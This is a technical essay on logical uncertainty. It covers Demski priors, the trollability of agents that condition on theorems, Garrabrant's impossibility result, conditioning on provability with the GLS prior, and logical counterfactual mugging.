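The Demski prior doesn't do this. Let g be the generalisation, and suppose the process draws with equal chances from g, φ(1), φ(2) and their negations. Any agent can see that g implies φ(1) and φ(2). The weak agent, which has proved neither case, gives g a probability of 7/24, or about 0.29. It gives φ(1) ∧ φ(2) a probability of 5/12, and since g implies both cases, conditioning on them raises g to (7/24)/(5/12) = 0.7. The strong agent has proved both cases, so its process discards ¬φ(1) and ¬φ(2). It then accepts g if it draws g before ¬g, which has a probability of 0.5.

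So proving the two cases raises the probability of the generalisation only from 0.29 to 0.5, while learning them from the machine raises it to 0.7. With three cases in the pool, the strong agent is still at 0.5, while the weak agent reaches 15/19, or about 0.79. More time to search for proofs won't help the strong agent, because the approximations converge to exactly 0.5.

*Problem of Old Evidence, the Paradox of Ignorance and Shapley Values* argues that the strong agent is right to be less impressed. It supposes that this agent knows other reasons why the small cases hold. Those reasons account for some of the evidence, so the generalisation has less left to explain, and the weak agent should lower its confidence too if it learns of them. This would be a fair point if the reasons shared something that applied only to small numbers. But one reply to the post points out that if each case has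 its own unconnected reason, the run of successes looks like a coincidence, which should raise confidence in the generalisation. Another reply objects that the strong agent's reasons are just its direct computations of φ for small n. Nobody picked those cases because they would succeed, so they ought to count as evidence.

According to the first of these replies, the strong agent also cannot simply be the weak agent with some extra knowledge. If it had gained that knowledge by conditioning, it would already have the higher confidence in g. Its conditional probabilities have changed as well. Given φ(1) and φ(2), the weak agent gives g a probability of 0.7 and the strong agent gives it 0.5. This is the two-update problem again, and the strong agent is like Glymour's physicist, who is already certain of the evidence and so cannot learn from it.

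The same reply raises the question of whether, under a suitable accuracy score, a more accurate prior must lead to more accurate beliefs after the same evidence. In the toy example, it need not. Suppose g is true. Before consulting the machine, the strong agent is more accurate about all three sentences, since it is certain of both cases and gives g a probability of 0.5, while the weak agent gives g 0.29. Afterwards the two agents agree on the cases, and the weak agent is more accurate about g. Any score that rewards higher probabilities for true sentences will therefore rank the strong agent higher before the consultation and the weak agent higher after it.

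The post's own remedy uses the Shapley value from game theory to measure how much each fact contributes to the agent's confidence, averaging over all the orders in which the agent could have learned the facts. But to calculate this average, the agent needs to know what it would believe without the cases it has proved, so it needs probabilities from before it proved anything.

### A prior that knows no logic

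This suggests a more direct solution, in which the agent starts with a distribution that contains no logic and conditions on each logical fact as it proves it. Its own proofs would then affect it in the same way as the machine's answers. In *Naturalistic Logical Updates*, Demski blames the paradox on treating the two differently, and claims that updating on provability removes it. The proposal resembles the one Pettigrew develops from Hacking.

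The hard part is finding a suitable distribution. It must give positive probability to the set of outcomes that obey logic, or the agent cannot condition on logic as a whole. A program must also be able to approximate the distribution that results from conditioning. The simplest candidate gives every sentence probability 1/2, independently of the rest, but the probabilities it gives to undecided sentences behave badly as proofs come in.

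The next candidate was the Solomonoff prior, a standard tool in the theory of prediction. It assigns each bit sequence the probability that a universal computer prints it when given random bits as input, which favours sequences with short programs. To apply it to logic, we number the sentences of PA and let the n-th bit of a sequence stand for the truth value of the n-th sentence.

This fails because, as *Is logic epistemically appropriate?* states in general form, the consistent outcomes have total probability zero under any computable distribution. The result follows from recursive inseparability, by the same repeated step that yields theorems with arbitrarily low probability. A random assignment's chance of getting every theorem and anti-theorem right is below 0.51^n for every n, so it is zero. The Solomonoff prior has the same defect, because no program fed with random bits has a positive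 chance of printing a complete and consistent set of truth values. Bayes' rule would therefore have to divide zero by zero. The agent could condition on finite batches of logical facts and take a limit, but Demski expected that to fail in much the same way as the coin flips.

Benja Fallenstein suggested giving the programs a halting oracle, an imaginary device that correctly reports whether any ordinary program will halt. A program with this oracle can decide which sentences follow from others, so some programs print consistent truth values and the agent can condition on logic. But ordinary computers have no oracle, and no ordinary program can even approximate the resulting probabilities.

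Another approach lets the programs print sentences in any order, without having to decide each one in turn. This makes logic itself one of the hypotheses, since a short program can list everything that PA proves. The Turing-machine variant of the Demski prior, due to Fallenstein, Demski and Garrabrant, takes this approach. The process, described in *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty A Modification to the Demski Prior*, runs a universal machine on random bits, reads the output as a possibly infinite list of sentences, and adds the whole list to the theory if it is consistent with what is already there. It then repeats this with fresh bits. A program can approximate the resulting probabilities by giving each consistency check more and more time.

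The variant still builds its theory from repeated draws, so adding a sentence as an axiom and conditioning on it still give different beliefs. The variant also seems to learn badly, according to *A Problem with the Modified Demski Prior*. Suppose the agent is watching a coin that lands heads 30% of the time. Programs that predict every toss keep getting eliminated, and after 1,000 tosses the share that has made no mistake is about 2^−881. A program can avoid this by printing nothing about the first 1,000 tosses. It only has to specify the number 1,000, which might take 20 bits and reduce its weight by a factor of 2^20. Such programs therefore come to dominate the agent's forecast of the next toss, even though the earlier tosses have not filtered out the bad forecasters among them. The argument is a proof sketch with an acknowledged gap, since it doesn't rule out that programs which predict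 only some of the tosses could keep the forecast accurate.

Backup machines were meant to ensure that every program eventually settles on its truth values while still letting it correct mistakes. In 2012 Demski considered programs that may revise any truth value any number of times, with the latest value counting, but no program can approximate the prior they produce. A backup machine limits these revisions. It writes a truth value for every sentence, in order, and puts a mark, initially 0, next to each value. It may change a value only while that value's mark is 0, and the change sets the mark to 1 and resets all later marks to 0. The first value can therefore change at most once, the second twice and the third four times, so every value eventually settles.

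This is enough to produce a complete and consistent set of truth values. The machine fills in provisional values and searches for contradictions. When it finds one among the first n values, it reverses the last of them that it is still allowed to change, and it may then change all the later values again. Since one such machine exists, consistent outcomes have positive probability, and the agent can condition on logic directly. These machines also can't leave any sentence without a truth value, and Demski thought that they would probably avoid the learning problem.

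A program can approximate the prior over backup machines, but it is unclear whether a program can still approximate that prior after it is conditioned on logic. Demski and Garrabrant spent little time on the question before moving on to other problems.

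## What happens when an agent updates on the theorem itself?

Updating on a theorem t means replacing P with P(· | t). This gives probability 1 to t and to everything that follows from it by propositional logic. An agent that has conditioned on x→y and later conditions on x is therefore certain of y without looking for another proof. The new assignment is still propositionally coherent, and a program can still compute it, since P(s | t) is P(s ∧ t) divided by P(t).

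Conditioning on a theorem t means dividing by P(t), so P(t) must be above zero. Demski calls an assignment weakly non-dogmatic if it gives no theorem of PA probability zero. Conditioning on theorems preserves this property. If s and t are theorems, then so is s ∧ t, so P(s ∧ t) and P(s | t) are both positive. A weakly non-dogmatic agent can therefore keep conditioning on theorems forever.

For a fixed, finite set of theorems, the order of updating makes no difference. Conditioning on t₁ and t₂ in either order gives P(· | t₁ ∧ t₂), so two agents that share a prior and have read the same hundred theorems assign the same probabilities to everything. But PA has infinitely many theorems, and at any point the agent has read only finitely many of them, so whoever chooses the order determines which theorems the agent has read by then.

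### Pushing a belief down and up again

The coin-flip prior shows how much this matters. It gives each sentence that propositional logic cannot break into simpler sentences probability 1/2, independently of the others. Truth tables then determine the probabilities of all compound sentences.

Let x be the conjecture that there are infinitely many twin primes. Let y₁ be "n + 1 = 1 + n for every number n", y₂ be "n + 2 = 2 + n for every number n", and so on. PA proves all of these easily, but the agent can't see the content of a sentence that uses "every", and it gives each of them probability 1/2. Since y₁ is a theorem, x→y₁ is a theorem too.

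Suppose a source now proves x→y₁ to the agent. Before the proof, the four combinations of truth values for x and y₁ were equally likely. The agent discards the one where x is true and y₁ is false. x is true in one of the remaining three, so P(x) falls from 1/2 to 1/3. A proof of x→y₂ lowers it to 1/5, because each implication with a new consequence halves the odds of x. After ten such implications, P(x) is 1/1025.

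The source uses falsehoods to raise the agent's belief in x again. Let z₁ be "n + 1 ≠ 1 + n for some number n", and define z₂, z₃ and the rest in the same way. PA refutes z₁, so it proves z₁→x for any x. When the agent updates on z₁→x, it discards the cases where z₁ is true and x is false, which doubles the odds of x.

| Theorems shown so far | Odds of x | P(x) |
|---|---|---|
| none | 1:1 | 0.5 |
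| x→y₁ | 1:2 | 0.333 |
| x→y₁ and x→y₂ | 1:4 | 0.2 |
| x→y₁ to x→y₁₀ | 1:1024 | 0.001 |
| the same ten, then z₁→x to z₁₀→x | 1:1 | 0.5 |
| the same ten, then z₁→x to z₂₀→x | 1024:1 | 0.999 |

None of these theorems has anything to do with twin primes. The thousandth implication also changes the odds as much as the first did, although we would like an agent that has already seen a thousand consequences of x to react less to the next one. As long as such implications keep coming, P(x) cannot converge to a value strictly between 0 and 1.

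If the agent also tossed separate coins for compound sentences, the source could halve the odds of x without using arithmetic, by proving that x implies x∨w for some new sentence w.

The trick depends on what the source leaves out. Suppose it has shown only x→y₁ and then proves y₁. Together the two theorems are equivalent to y₁, which is independent of x, so P(x) returns to 1/2. An agent that noticed y₁ among the steps of the original proof and conditioned on it too would not have been misled, but the rule under discussion uses only the final line of the proof.

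The source can also keep P(x) low without hiding any y permanently. Before it proves y₁ to y₁₀, it can prove x→y₁₁ to x→y₂₀, and before it proves y₁₁ to y₂₀, it can prove ten more implications, and so on. The agent eventually sees a proof of every y, but there are always at least ten implications whose consequences it has not yet seen proved, so P(x) never rises above 1/1025.

### The same trick against any computable prior

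Replacing the coin-flip prior with a more sensible one, under which n + 1 = 1 + n is likely, does not remove the problem. *All Mathematicians are Trollable* gives a proof of this, which Demski credits mainly to Scott Garrabrant. Let P be computable, propositionally coherent and weakly non-dogmatic, and let x be any sentence with P(x) strictly between 0 and 1. Then a source can choose theorems of PA that move the agent's belief in x arbitrarily close to 0 or 1.

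The source begins by looking for a theorem y with P(y | x) at most 1/2. There must be one, because otherwise a program could separate the theorems of PA from the anti-theorems by comparing P(s | x) with 1/2. (A program that only approximates P(s | x) can't always tell when the value is exactly 1/2. The repeated step used earlier to find improbable theorems gets around this, since two rounds of it already produce a theorem with a probability below 0.27 given x.)

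The source then proves x→y to the agent. By truth tables, x ∧ (x→y) is equivalent to x ∧ y, and ¬x ∧ (x→y) is equivalent to ¬x. The new odds of x are therefore

P(x | x→y) / P(¬x | x→y) = P(x ∧ y) / P(¬x) = P(y | x) × [P(x) / P(¬x)].

The update multiplies the odds of x by P(y | x), which is at most 1/2. For example, let P(x) = 0.5 and P(y | x) = 0.4. The update removes the cases where x is true and y is false, which have probability 0.3. This leaves 0.2 for x and 0.5 for ¬x, so P(x) falls to 0.2/0.7, or about 0.286.

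To raise the belief, the source does the same to ¬x. It finds a theorem y′ with P(y′ | ¬x) at most 1/2 and proves ¬x→y′, which at least halves the odds of ¬x and so at least doubles the odds of x. If we write z for ¬y′, this implication is equivalent to z→x, the form used against the coin-flip prior.

The agent's new beliefs are again computable, propositionally coherent and weakly non-dogmatic, so the source can repeat either step. It can also insert runs of such steps into any list of PA's theorems, so an agent that eventually sees every theorem may still never converge. The one exception is when P(x ∧ y) is zero, because the update then makes the agent certain of ¬x and no later theorem can change that. This never happens to an undecidable x under the coin-flip prior, or under any other prior that gives positive probability to every propositionally satisfiable sentence, so the source can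 keep the agent's belief in x swinging forever.

Finding a suitable y is mechanical, though it takes computing time. The source can run the agent's program on the theorems of PA one by one, calculating P(y | x) for each until it finds a value low enough. It can also build y directly, using the self-defeating program Q from the proof of inseparability. In this version, Q calculates the probability that the agent would assign, given x, to Q answering "yes", and then gives the answer the agent considers less likely. Running Q takes longer than calculating the agent's estimate because Q includes that calculation.

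The Banach–Tarski paradox fits the same formula, with set theory minus the axiom of choice in place of PA. Let x be the axiom of choice and y the claim that one ball can be turned into two. Suppose a mathematician gives x a probability of 0.9, but gives y only 0.1 even if x is true. On seeing the proof of x→y, she multiplies her odds of 9:1 by 0.1, and her confidence in the axiom drops to about 47%. This single update is reasonable. The problem arises when someone selects a long series of such surprises and leaves out the ones that would count in favour of x.

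### Why computability matters

None of this would affect a logically omniscient agent, because no proof changes its beliefs. But more computing power would not be enough to produce such beliefs. *At the Edge of Putnam's Program* (Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel, 2026) shows that no formula of arithmetic can define an assignment that gives probability 1 to every truth of arithmetic. Such a formula would also define arithmetical truth, which Alfred Tarski proved impossible. If the assignment only has to respect provability, a formula of arithmetic can define it, but no program can compute it.

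Random bits don't help a program answer PA's questions consistently either, as the failure of the Solomonoff prior showed. Levin's *Forbidden Information* strengthens a 1972 result of Jockusch and Soare by showing that a randomized program's chance of answering all n-bit questions consistently is at most 2^−n, apart from a small correction.

As an agent with a computable prior keeps reading, the prior probability of everything it has read shrinks towards zero. In *Logical Induction*, Garrabrant and colleagues use this fact to explain why conditioning a universal semimeasure (a Solomonoff-type prior) on more axioms of PA each day doesn't produce good beliefs about logic. The conditional probabilities "may misbehave" because their denominators go to zero.

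The coin-flip example shows the same thing on a small scale. When P(x) has fallen to 1/1025, the agent assigns a probability of exactly 1/1024 to the next twenty implications, z₁→x to z₂₀→x, all being true. When it learns that they are, P(x) rises to 1024/1025. The agent then assigns the same low probability to twenty new implications bringing P(x) back down, so by its own prior each swing is roughly a one-in-a-thousand coincidence.

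The standard convergence theorems therefore don't rule out endless swings in a Bayesian agent's belief in x. They guarantee that the belief will settle down with probability 1 under the agent's own prior, and endless swings have probability zero under that prior. We can usually ignore events of probability zero, but here updating on the theorems of PA can produce one.

### How an agent can mislead itself

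The agent's own theorem prover can do the same damage as an adversary, since we have no reason to expect its search order to balance the surprises for x against those for ¬x.

Suppose an agent with the coin-flip prior runs a prover that finds only implications of the forms x→y and z→x, with a fresh y or z each time. The two forms turn up at random with equal probability. Each theorem then halves or doubles the odds of x. After a hundred theorems, the odds are typically about ten net halvings or doublings from where they started. In about 37% of such runs, the agent ends with odds of at least 1024:1 for or against x, even though it has learned nothing relevant and nobody has tried to deceive it. A longer search typically moves the odds further.

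A reader's comment on *All Mathematicians are Trollable* suggests that a well-behaved prover might limit the problem. If the prover always followed a proof of x→y with a proof of ¬x→y, P(x) would alternate between 1/2 and 1/3 under the coin-flip prior. It would never converge, but the commenter thinks staying within a narrow range is good enough, and asks what conditions on the prover would ensure this in general.

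This safeguard works less well with other priors. The two implications together are equivalent to y, so an agent that updates on both assigns x the probability P(x | y). Under the coin-flip prior this equals P(x), but an agent with more structured beliefs may regard y as evidence about x. A series of theorems that it finds more probable under ¬x than under x will still drive P(x) down, even if the prover pairs every implication.

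Demski asks whether the agent needs principles for choosing which proofs to look at next. He considers the dependence on order a bad sign because earlier results on logical uncertainty required little of the theorem prover.

Demski argues that a source can manipulate the agent's beliefs even about sentences that PA will later prove or refute. Until the proof arrives, the argument applies whether or not x is undecidable. This answers the objection that the problem matters little because nobody will ever find out that the agent was wrong if PA never settles x, and the agent will eventually get the right answer if PA does.

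Suppose that x is a theorem with a very long proof, and that a source has pushed P(x) down to 1/1025. The agent would accept a bet that wins £1 if x is false and loses £1,000 if x is true, and it would lose the bet when the proof was found. It can't avoid this by waiting until the matter is settled, because no program can calculate how long the shortest proof of an arbitrary theorem might be. If it has to act before then, it will act on the beliefs it has formed from its reading so far.

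### A related limit for agents with unlimited computing power

A similar argument works against agents that can see every consequence of their assumptions. Garrabrant (2015), in *No Good Logical Conditional Probability*, considers a function P(s | T) that gives the probability of a sentence s on the assumption of a theory T, where T can be any consistent set of sentences, finite or infinite. He calls the function coherent if it meets three conditions:

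1. P(s₁ | T) + … + P(s_k | T) = 1 whenever T proves that exactly one of s₁, …, s_k is true.
2. P(s ∧ r | T) is the product of P(r | T) and P(s | T ∪ {r}).
3. P(s | R) ≤ P(s | R ∪ T) for all theories R and T such that s entails the whole of T.

The first two are the usual laws of probability. The third is that a claim cannot become less probable when we learn things it entails. None of them requires P to be computable.

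It seems reasonable to ask as well that P(s | T) equal 1 only when T proves s, so that the agent is never certain without a proof. Garrabrant shows that no coherent P has this property. His proof builds an infinite theory out of implications, much as the source does against the coin-flip prior:

1. Pick a sentence s that pure logic neither proves nor refutes, and start with the empty theory T₀.
2. At stage n, pick a sentence r that remains open even if we add s to Tₙ, so that Tₙ proves neither s→r nor s→¬r.
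3. The agent divides P(s | Tₙ) between s ∧ r and s ∧ ¬r, so at least one of them gets no more than half. If it is s ∧ r, add s→r to the theory. Otherwise add s→¬r.
4. The addition at least halves the odds of s, by the same calculation as before. Go back to step 2 with the larger theory.

Let T∞ be the theory that contains all of these implications. Since ¬s proves every one of them, condition 3 makes ¬s at least as probable given T∞ as given any Tₙ. The odds of s given T∞ are therefore at most 1/2ⁿ times the original odds, for every n. So either the agent was already certain about s at the start or it is certain of ¬s given T∞. But neither T₀ nor T∞ settles s, because we chose s to be undecided by the empty theory T₀, and each step adds only an implication compatible with both s and ¬s.

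This case differs from trolling in two ways. The implications here are new assumptions that the earlier theory leaves open, whereas a troll shows only theorems of PA. And the belief doesn't have to reach an extreme until the agent has accepted the whole infinite list.

A series of coin tosses helps explain the result. Let s be an unrelated claim, and let the r's be the claims that the first toss lands heads, the second toss lands heads, and so on. Then T∞ means that if s is true, the tosses come out in one exact infinite sequence. Any particular infinite sequence of fair tosses has probability zero, so an agent that updates on T∞ gives s probability zero too, even though s is not impossible. Orthonormal, a commenter on the post, finds the theorem intuitive for this kind of reason and isn't troubled that the rule against unproved certainty fails for arbitrary theories.

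Some accounts of probability even require the rule to fail. Haim Gaifman's condition, which Mercier and colleagues also discuss, requires the probability of "φ(n) for every n" to be the limit of the probabilities of longer and longer finite conjunctions of its instances. If the generalisation starts with a positive probability, conditioning on more and more instances raises that probability towards 1. But even all the instances together do not prove the generalisation, because a proof can use only finitely many of them. Charlie Steiner remarks in the comments that Garrabrant asks for basically the opposite of Gaifman's condition, so people evidently have conflicting intuitions about what makes a logical conditional probability good.

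Steiner also shows that condition 3 follows from the other two when T is finite. If s proves T, then s ∧ T is equivalent to s, so condition 2 gives P(s | R) = P(T | R) × P(s | R ∪ T), which is at most P(s | R ∪ T). Garrabrant replies that the proof needs condition 3 for an infinite theory, in the step from the Tₙ to T∞. He leaves open whether the theorem holds without the condition, but suspects that the condition is necessary.

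János Kramár objects to the demand that P handle every infinite theory. To write down T∞, one has to know at each stage which half of s the agent finds less probable. If no program can compute P, probably no program can list T∞ either, and it's hard to see why an agent should have to condition on a set of assumptions that nobody could state. Benja Fallenstein replies that the agent's opinions may be the only obstacle to listing T∞. We can add a new predicate Q to the language of arithmetic, with no axioms about it, and let s be Q(0) and the r's be Q(1), Q(2) and so on. A program that could compute the agent's opinions about Q could then list the whole theory. Kramár's objection therefore applies only to agents whose opinions no program can compute.

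## Why update on provability instead of on the theorem?

The agents in the last section respond to a proof of x by conditioning on x. In *Naturalistic Logical Updates*, Demski argues that an agent should instead condition on □x, the claim that PA proves x. He proposed this before the result about trolling, for two reasons unrelated to manipulation. One is that an agent should treat its own proofs the same way as proofs from elsewhere. The other is that an agent planning ahead would not want its later self to condition on x.

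### Proofs from another computer

Suppose an agent's program includes a theorem prover for PA, and a nearby computer runs a copy of that prover. When the computer prints x, the agent observes a fact about the computer. If the agent is confident that the computer works, it becomes almost certain that PA proves x, so conditioning on the printout is almost the same as conditioning on □x.

Now suppose the agent's own prover finds the proof first. If the agent has a built-in rule to condition on x whenever this happens, its beliefs depend on which of two identical programs found the proof. The difference can be large: in the small example with x→y, where x started at probability 1/2, conditioning on x→y lowered the probability of x to 1/3, and conditioning on □(x→y) raised it to 2/3.

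Demski calls an update naturalistic if it doesn't depend on where the proof came from. Conditioning on □x is naturalistic because □x is a claim about PA rather than about any particular machine. The agent still knows its own prover perfectly and can only be nearly certain about someone else's, but this affects only the strength of the evidence.

This is also how Demski removes Christiano's paradox of ignorance, where a strong agent that had already proved the small cases learned more slowly than a weak one. PA proves the output of every computation that halts, so a report from a reliable machine that φ(1) holds is also evidence for □φ(1). The strong agent conditions on □φ(1), □φ(2) and □φ(3) as it finds the proofs, and the weak agent conditions on the same claims when the machine reports each case. If they started with the same prior, they end with the same beliefs, and the strong agent reaches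 them sooner. How much confidence three cases should give them in the generalisation depends on the prior.

### A bet on a digit of π

Demski's other argument starts from a puzzle about a digit of π. Omega, a being that is almost perfectly trustworthy and very good at prediction, has calculated the millionth binary digit of π. Before calculating it, Omega committed to the following procedure. If the digit is 0, it asks you for $100. If the digit is 1, it gives you $10,000, but only if you would have paid the $100 had the digit been 0. Omega now tells you that the digit is 0 and asks for the money.

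Decision theorists call this a counterfactual mugging with a logical coin. Someone who does not know the digit gives each value a probability of 1/2, so they expect a policy of paying to be worth 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950. If they then calculate that the digit is 0, they become certain that paying would lose them $100. An agent that expects to meet Omega therefore has a reason to avoid learning the digit, or to commit to paying before learning it.

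Vladimir Slepnev discussed a version of this problem, which he credits to Wei Dai, in *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* (2012). There, you will have enough computing power to check the digit after receiving the offer, but you must choose your decision procedure in advance, while you are still uncertain. You would probably choose a procedure that pays even when it has a proof that the digit came out the wrong way. This conclusion is uncomfortable because the digit's value may by then be as obvious to you as 2 + 2 = 4.

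Updateless decision theory (UDT) handles the version with an ordinary coin. A UDT agent uses its original prior to choose the policy with the highest expected utility, where a policy specifies what to do after each possible observation. It then follows this policy whatever it observes. If the coin lands badly, the agent still pays, because a policy of paying had the higher expected utility at the start. But if a digit of π replaces the coin, a UDT agent whose theorem prover keeps removing impossible worlds from its prior will refuse to pay, because calculating the digit removes the worlds where it is 1. To pay, the agent must be updateless about logic too. It must evaluate its policies with a fixed prior that gives some weight to worlds where mathematical facts are different.

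Demski reports an argument from Scott Garrabrant for the same conclusion. To find out whether you would pay, Omega has to simulate you, and the simulated you also seems to see a proof that the digit is 0. You can't tell from the proof whether you are in the real world or in the simulation, because a simulator could fake your reasoning. Garrabrant advises following the policy you would have endorsed beforehand, without assigning probabilities to the two possibilities.

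The connection with proofs is that a policy has to include instructions for what to do if x turns out to be provable. The worlds where PA proves x contribute

P(□x) × E(utility | □x)

to the policy's expected utility. If nothing that happens in the other worlds depends on these instructions, the best instructions are the ones that do best under P(· | □x). (In the mugging this condition fails, because Omega's payment in one world depends on what the agent does in another.) Ideally, an updateless agent would therefore act like an agent that conditions on □x, except where the worlds interact.

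Suppose an agent with the beliefs in the x→y example expects someone to offer it a £1 bet at even odds, for or against x, after it finds a proof of x→y. Given that x→y is provable, it gives x a probability of 2/3, so it plans to bet on x and expects to gain about 33p. If its later self conditions on x→y rather than on its provability, it will give x a probability of 1/3 and bet against x. The agent expects that bet to lose about 33p, so it will remove the rule of conditioning on x→y from its program if it can.

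In a comment on *Naturalistic Logical Updates*, Slepnev found it "a bit suspicious" to condition on provability rather than truth, and wondered whether he had misunderstood the objection to the simpler rule. Demski replied that an updateless agent would not endorse updating on x, because it does not assume that whatever its future self proves is true. Strictly speaking, though, this argument supports conditioning on whatever event will change the later self's mind, which is the discovery of a proof. It supports conditioning on □x only if that discovery is equivalent to □x, and Demski later doubted that it is.

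### What PA can prove about its own proofs

To condition on □x, the agent needs a prior that relates claims about provability to claims about numbers. GL, named after Gödel and Löb, is a logic for reasoning about provability. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic*, it consists of ordinary propositional logic with two further axioms,

- □(A→B) → (□A→□B), which means that provable premises have provable conclusions, and
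- □(□A→A) → □A, which is Löb's theorem stated inside the logic,

and the rule that if A is a theorem of GL, then so is □A.

Robert Solovay proved in 1976 that GL proves a formula if and only if PA proves every sentence we can get by replacing the formula's letters with arithmetical sentences. As *A primer on provability logic* points out, we can therefore find out what GL proves by thinking about PA, without memorising GL's axioms. GL is also decidable, which means that a program that always halts can determine whether any given formula is a theorem. PA is not, and this difference will make Demski's prior computable.

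Löb's theorem concerns how far PA can prove its own reliability. Everything PA proves about the natural numbers is true, so □x→x is true for every x. But Martin Löb showed that PA proves □x→x only if it proves x. His proof builds a sentence that refers to its own provability.

1. By Gödel's method of self-reference, there is a sentence B that PA proves equivalent to □B→x. In effect, B means "if I am provable, then x".
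2. If B is provable, then so is □B→x. Hence PA proves □B → (□□B→□x).
3. PA also proves □B→□□B, because it can check any proof of B step by step. Combining this with step 2 gives □B→□x.
4. By our assumption, □x→x. So PA proves □B→x.
5. This is equivalent to B, so PA proves B, and therefore also proves □B.
6. From □B and □B→x, PA proves x.

If x is "0 = 1", then □x→x means that PA is consistent. Löb's theorem then yields Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, that PA cannot prove its own consistency unless it is inconsistent. If x is an open conjecture, Löb's theorem means that PA can't rule out □x and ¬x both holding unless it can prove x, although they never do both hold.

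### Why GL is not enough

A prior that obeys only GL can have the same gap. The Demski prior builds a random theory by drawing sentences and keeping those consistent with the ones already kept. In a toy version, it draws x, ¬x, □x and ¬□x with equal probability, where x is an atomic sentence. If consistency is judged by GL alone, x and ¬x can each occur with either □x or ¬□x, and x is independent of □x. An agent that learns that PA proves x therefore still gives x a probability of 1/2.

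GLS supplies the missing connection by adding □A→A, for every A, to the theorems of GL. Once the process has kept either □x or ¬x, it now has to discard the other.

| x | □x | Consistency judged by GL | Consistency judged by GLS |
|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | 1/4 | 3/8 |
| true | false | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| false | true | 1/4 | 0 |
| false | false | 1/4 | 3/8 |
| **Probability of x** | | 1/2 | 5/8 |
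| **Probability of x given □x** | | 1/2 | 1 |

(With GLS, x starts above 1/2 only because the pool contains □x but not □¬x. If we add □¬x and its negation, the starting probability is 1/2 again.)

GL is the logic of what PA can prove about provability, and GLS is the logic of what is true about it. The consistency of PA, for example, is a theorem of GLS but not of GL. GLS is also decidable. To test a formula, we assume □B→B for each of its subformulas of the form □B, then check whether GL can derive the formula from these finitely many assumptions.

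GLS does not include GL's rule that □A is a theorem whenever A is. Adding the rule would make GLS inconsistent. Applying it to the axiom □(0=1)→(0=1) would give □(□(0=1)→(0=1)). Löb's axiom would then give □(0=1), and the first axiom would give 0 = 1.

Demski's second reason for rejecting GL seems to be mistaken. He thinks GL's rule would commit the agent to believing that everything true is provable, and so that PA proves or refutes every sentence. But the rule applies only to theorems of GL, not to every sentence the random process keeps. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives □p ∨ □¬p as an example of a formula that GL does not prove, and in the table, x and ¬□x can hold together under GL. Demski's main reason doesn't depend on this one.

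### The GLS prior

Demski's construction is the full Demski prior with a new consistency test. The process draws sentences from a computable distribution that gives every sentence of PA a positive probability, and tests each one as follows.

1. Form the conjunction of the new sentence with all the sentences kept so far.
2. Treat every part of it as an opaque block unless it is built with "and", "or", "not", "if … then" or □.
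3. If GLS proves the negation of the result, discard the new sentence. Otherwise keep it.

Unlike the consistency check in the original prior, this test always halts.

A program can therefore calculate P(s) to any accuracy. It explores the possible runs of the process, and stops following a run once the theory contains s or ¬s. Because GLS includes propositional logic, a consistent theory can't rule out both, so each draw has some minimum chance of settling the matter. If s and ¬s each have a 1% chance of being drawn, the probability that a run is still unsettled after 1,000 draws is at most 0.99^1000, which is less than one in 20,000. (The program can ignore sentences that are very unlikely to be drawn, at a small and known cost in accuracy.)

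We also have P(x | □x) = 1, because a theory that contains □x can never accept ¬x but must eventually accept x or ¬x. Conditioning on □x requires P(□x) to be positive, which always holds if x is a theorem of PA. In that case □x is true, and GLS proves only truths about provability, so the process would keep □x if it drew □x first. The same is true of any finite list of theorems, so the agent can keep updating as it reads.

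Demski's own definition of a naturalistic logical update uses partitions of truth, which are finite sets of sentences of which exactly one is true. Take the ten claims that a certain decimal digit of π is 0, is 1, and so on up to 9. These claims are consistent with one another in propositional logic, so a propositionally coherent agent may give each one a probability of 0.5, for a total of 5. Let C be the sentence that exactly one of the ten is true, which is a theorem of PA. Demski requires that conditioning on □C bring the total to 1. The GLS prior meets this requirement because conditioning on □C makes C certain, and a propositionally coherent agent that is certain of C must give the ten claims probabilities that sum to 1. The requirement covers only partitions that PA can prove, since no agent could become coherent by conditioning on constraints that contradict one another.

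Demski argues that an agent can be certain of □x→x for every x without contradicting Löb's theorem. The theorem implies that a consistent system that can prove basic facts about its own proofs, as PA can, cannot prove □x→x for every x when □ means provability in that same system. But here □ always means provability in PA, while the agent's beliefs amount to a stronger system, PA plus some true statements about what PA proves. He compares this to using PA together with the axiom "PA is consistent" to reason about PA. Löb's theorem would be a problem only if the agent also believed that everything provable in the *stronger* system was true, and nothing in the construction gives it that belief.

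The agent therefore believes what a prover for PA proves, but it does not automatically believe a prover that uses the agent's own stronger assumptions. Demski points out that this does not matter for claims about what GLS proves, because the agent can check those itself.

### What the GLS prior cannot do

*Naturalistic Logical Updates* does not prove that the agent's probabilities converge as it conditions on more and more theorems, or that their limits would be coherent if they did. Demski says so, and his follow-up, *All Mathematicians are Trollable*, shows that convergence can fail.

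The agent also can't learn from a failed search for a proof, although a mathematician who has looked for one for years without success usually loses some confidence in the conjecture. Write □ₙx for "x has a PA proof of length at most n". The probability laws already imply that

P(x) = P(□ₙx) P(x | □ₙx) + P(¬□ₙx) P(x | ¬□ₙx).

If finding a short proof makes x certain, failing to find one must lower the probability of x. With P(x) = 0.6 and P(□ₙx) = 0.2, a failed search lowers it to (0.6 − 0.2)/0.8 = 0.5. But the GLS prior treats □ₙx as an opaque formula with no connection to x, so conditioning on □ₙx or its negation need not change the probability of x. Demski suggests adding the connection for every n, but does not prove that the resulting prior would still be computable. GLS is decidable, but that isn't enough to prove the new prior computable, because GLS has no symbol for proofs of limited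 length.

### Seeing a proof is not the same event as provability

Demski later found a gap in his argument. The planning agent was supposed to ask what it should believe in a future where it has found a proof of x. The GLS prior specifies what to believe in a world where □x is true, but nothing in GLS connects finding a proof of x with □x being true, so the agent can imagine a future in which its prover has produced a proof of x but □x is false.

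We can see the effect by adding O, "my prover has output a proof of x", and its negation ¬O to the toy example's pool of sentences. GLS treats O as another opaque block, so the process accepts or rejects it without regard to x or □x. The probability of x given □x is still 1, but the probability of x given O is 5/8, the same as before the agent saw its prover succeed.

The designer can fix this by adding a special link that makes the program condition on □x whenever the prover outputs x. But then the agent relies on its own prover in a way that does not extend to other provers, and the update is no longer naturalistic. The link is needed even though PA can probably prove that if this prover outputs x, then x is provable, because the agent would have to learn that theorem from its prover too.

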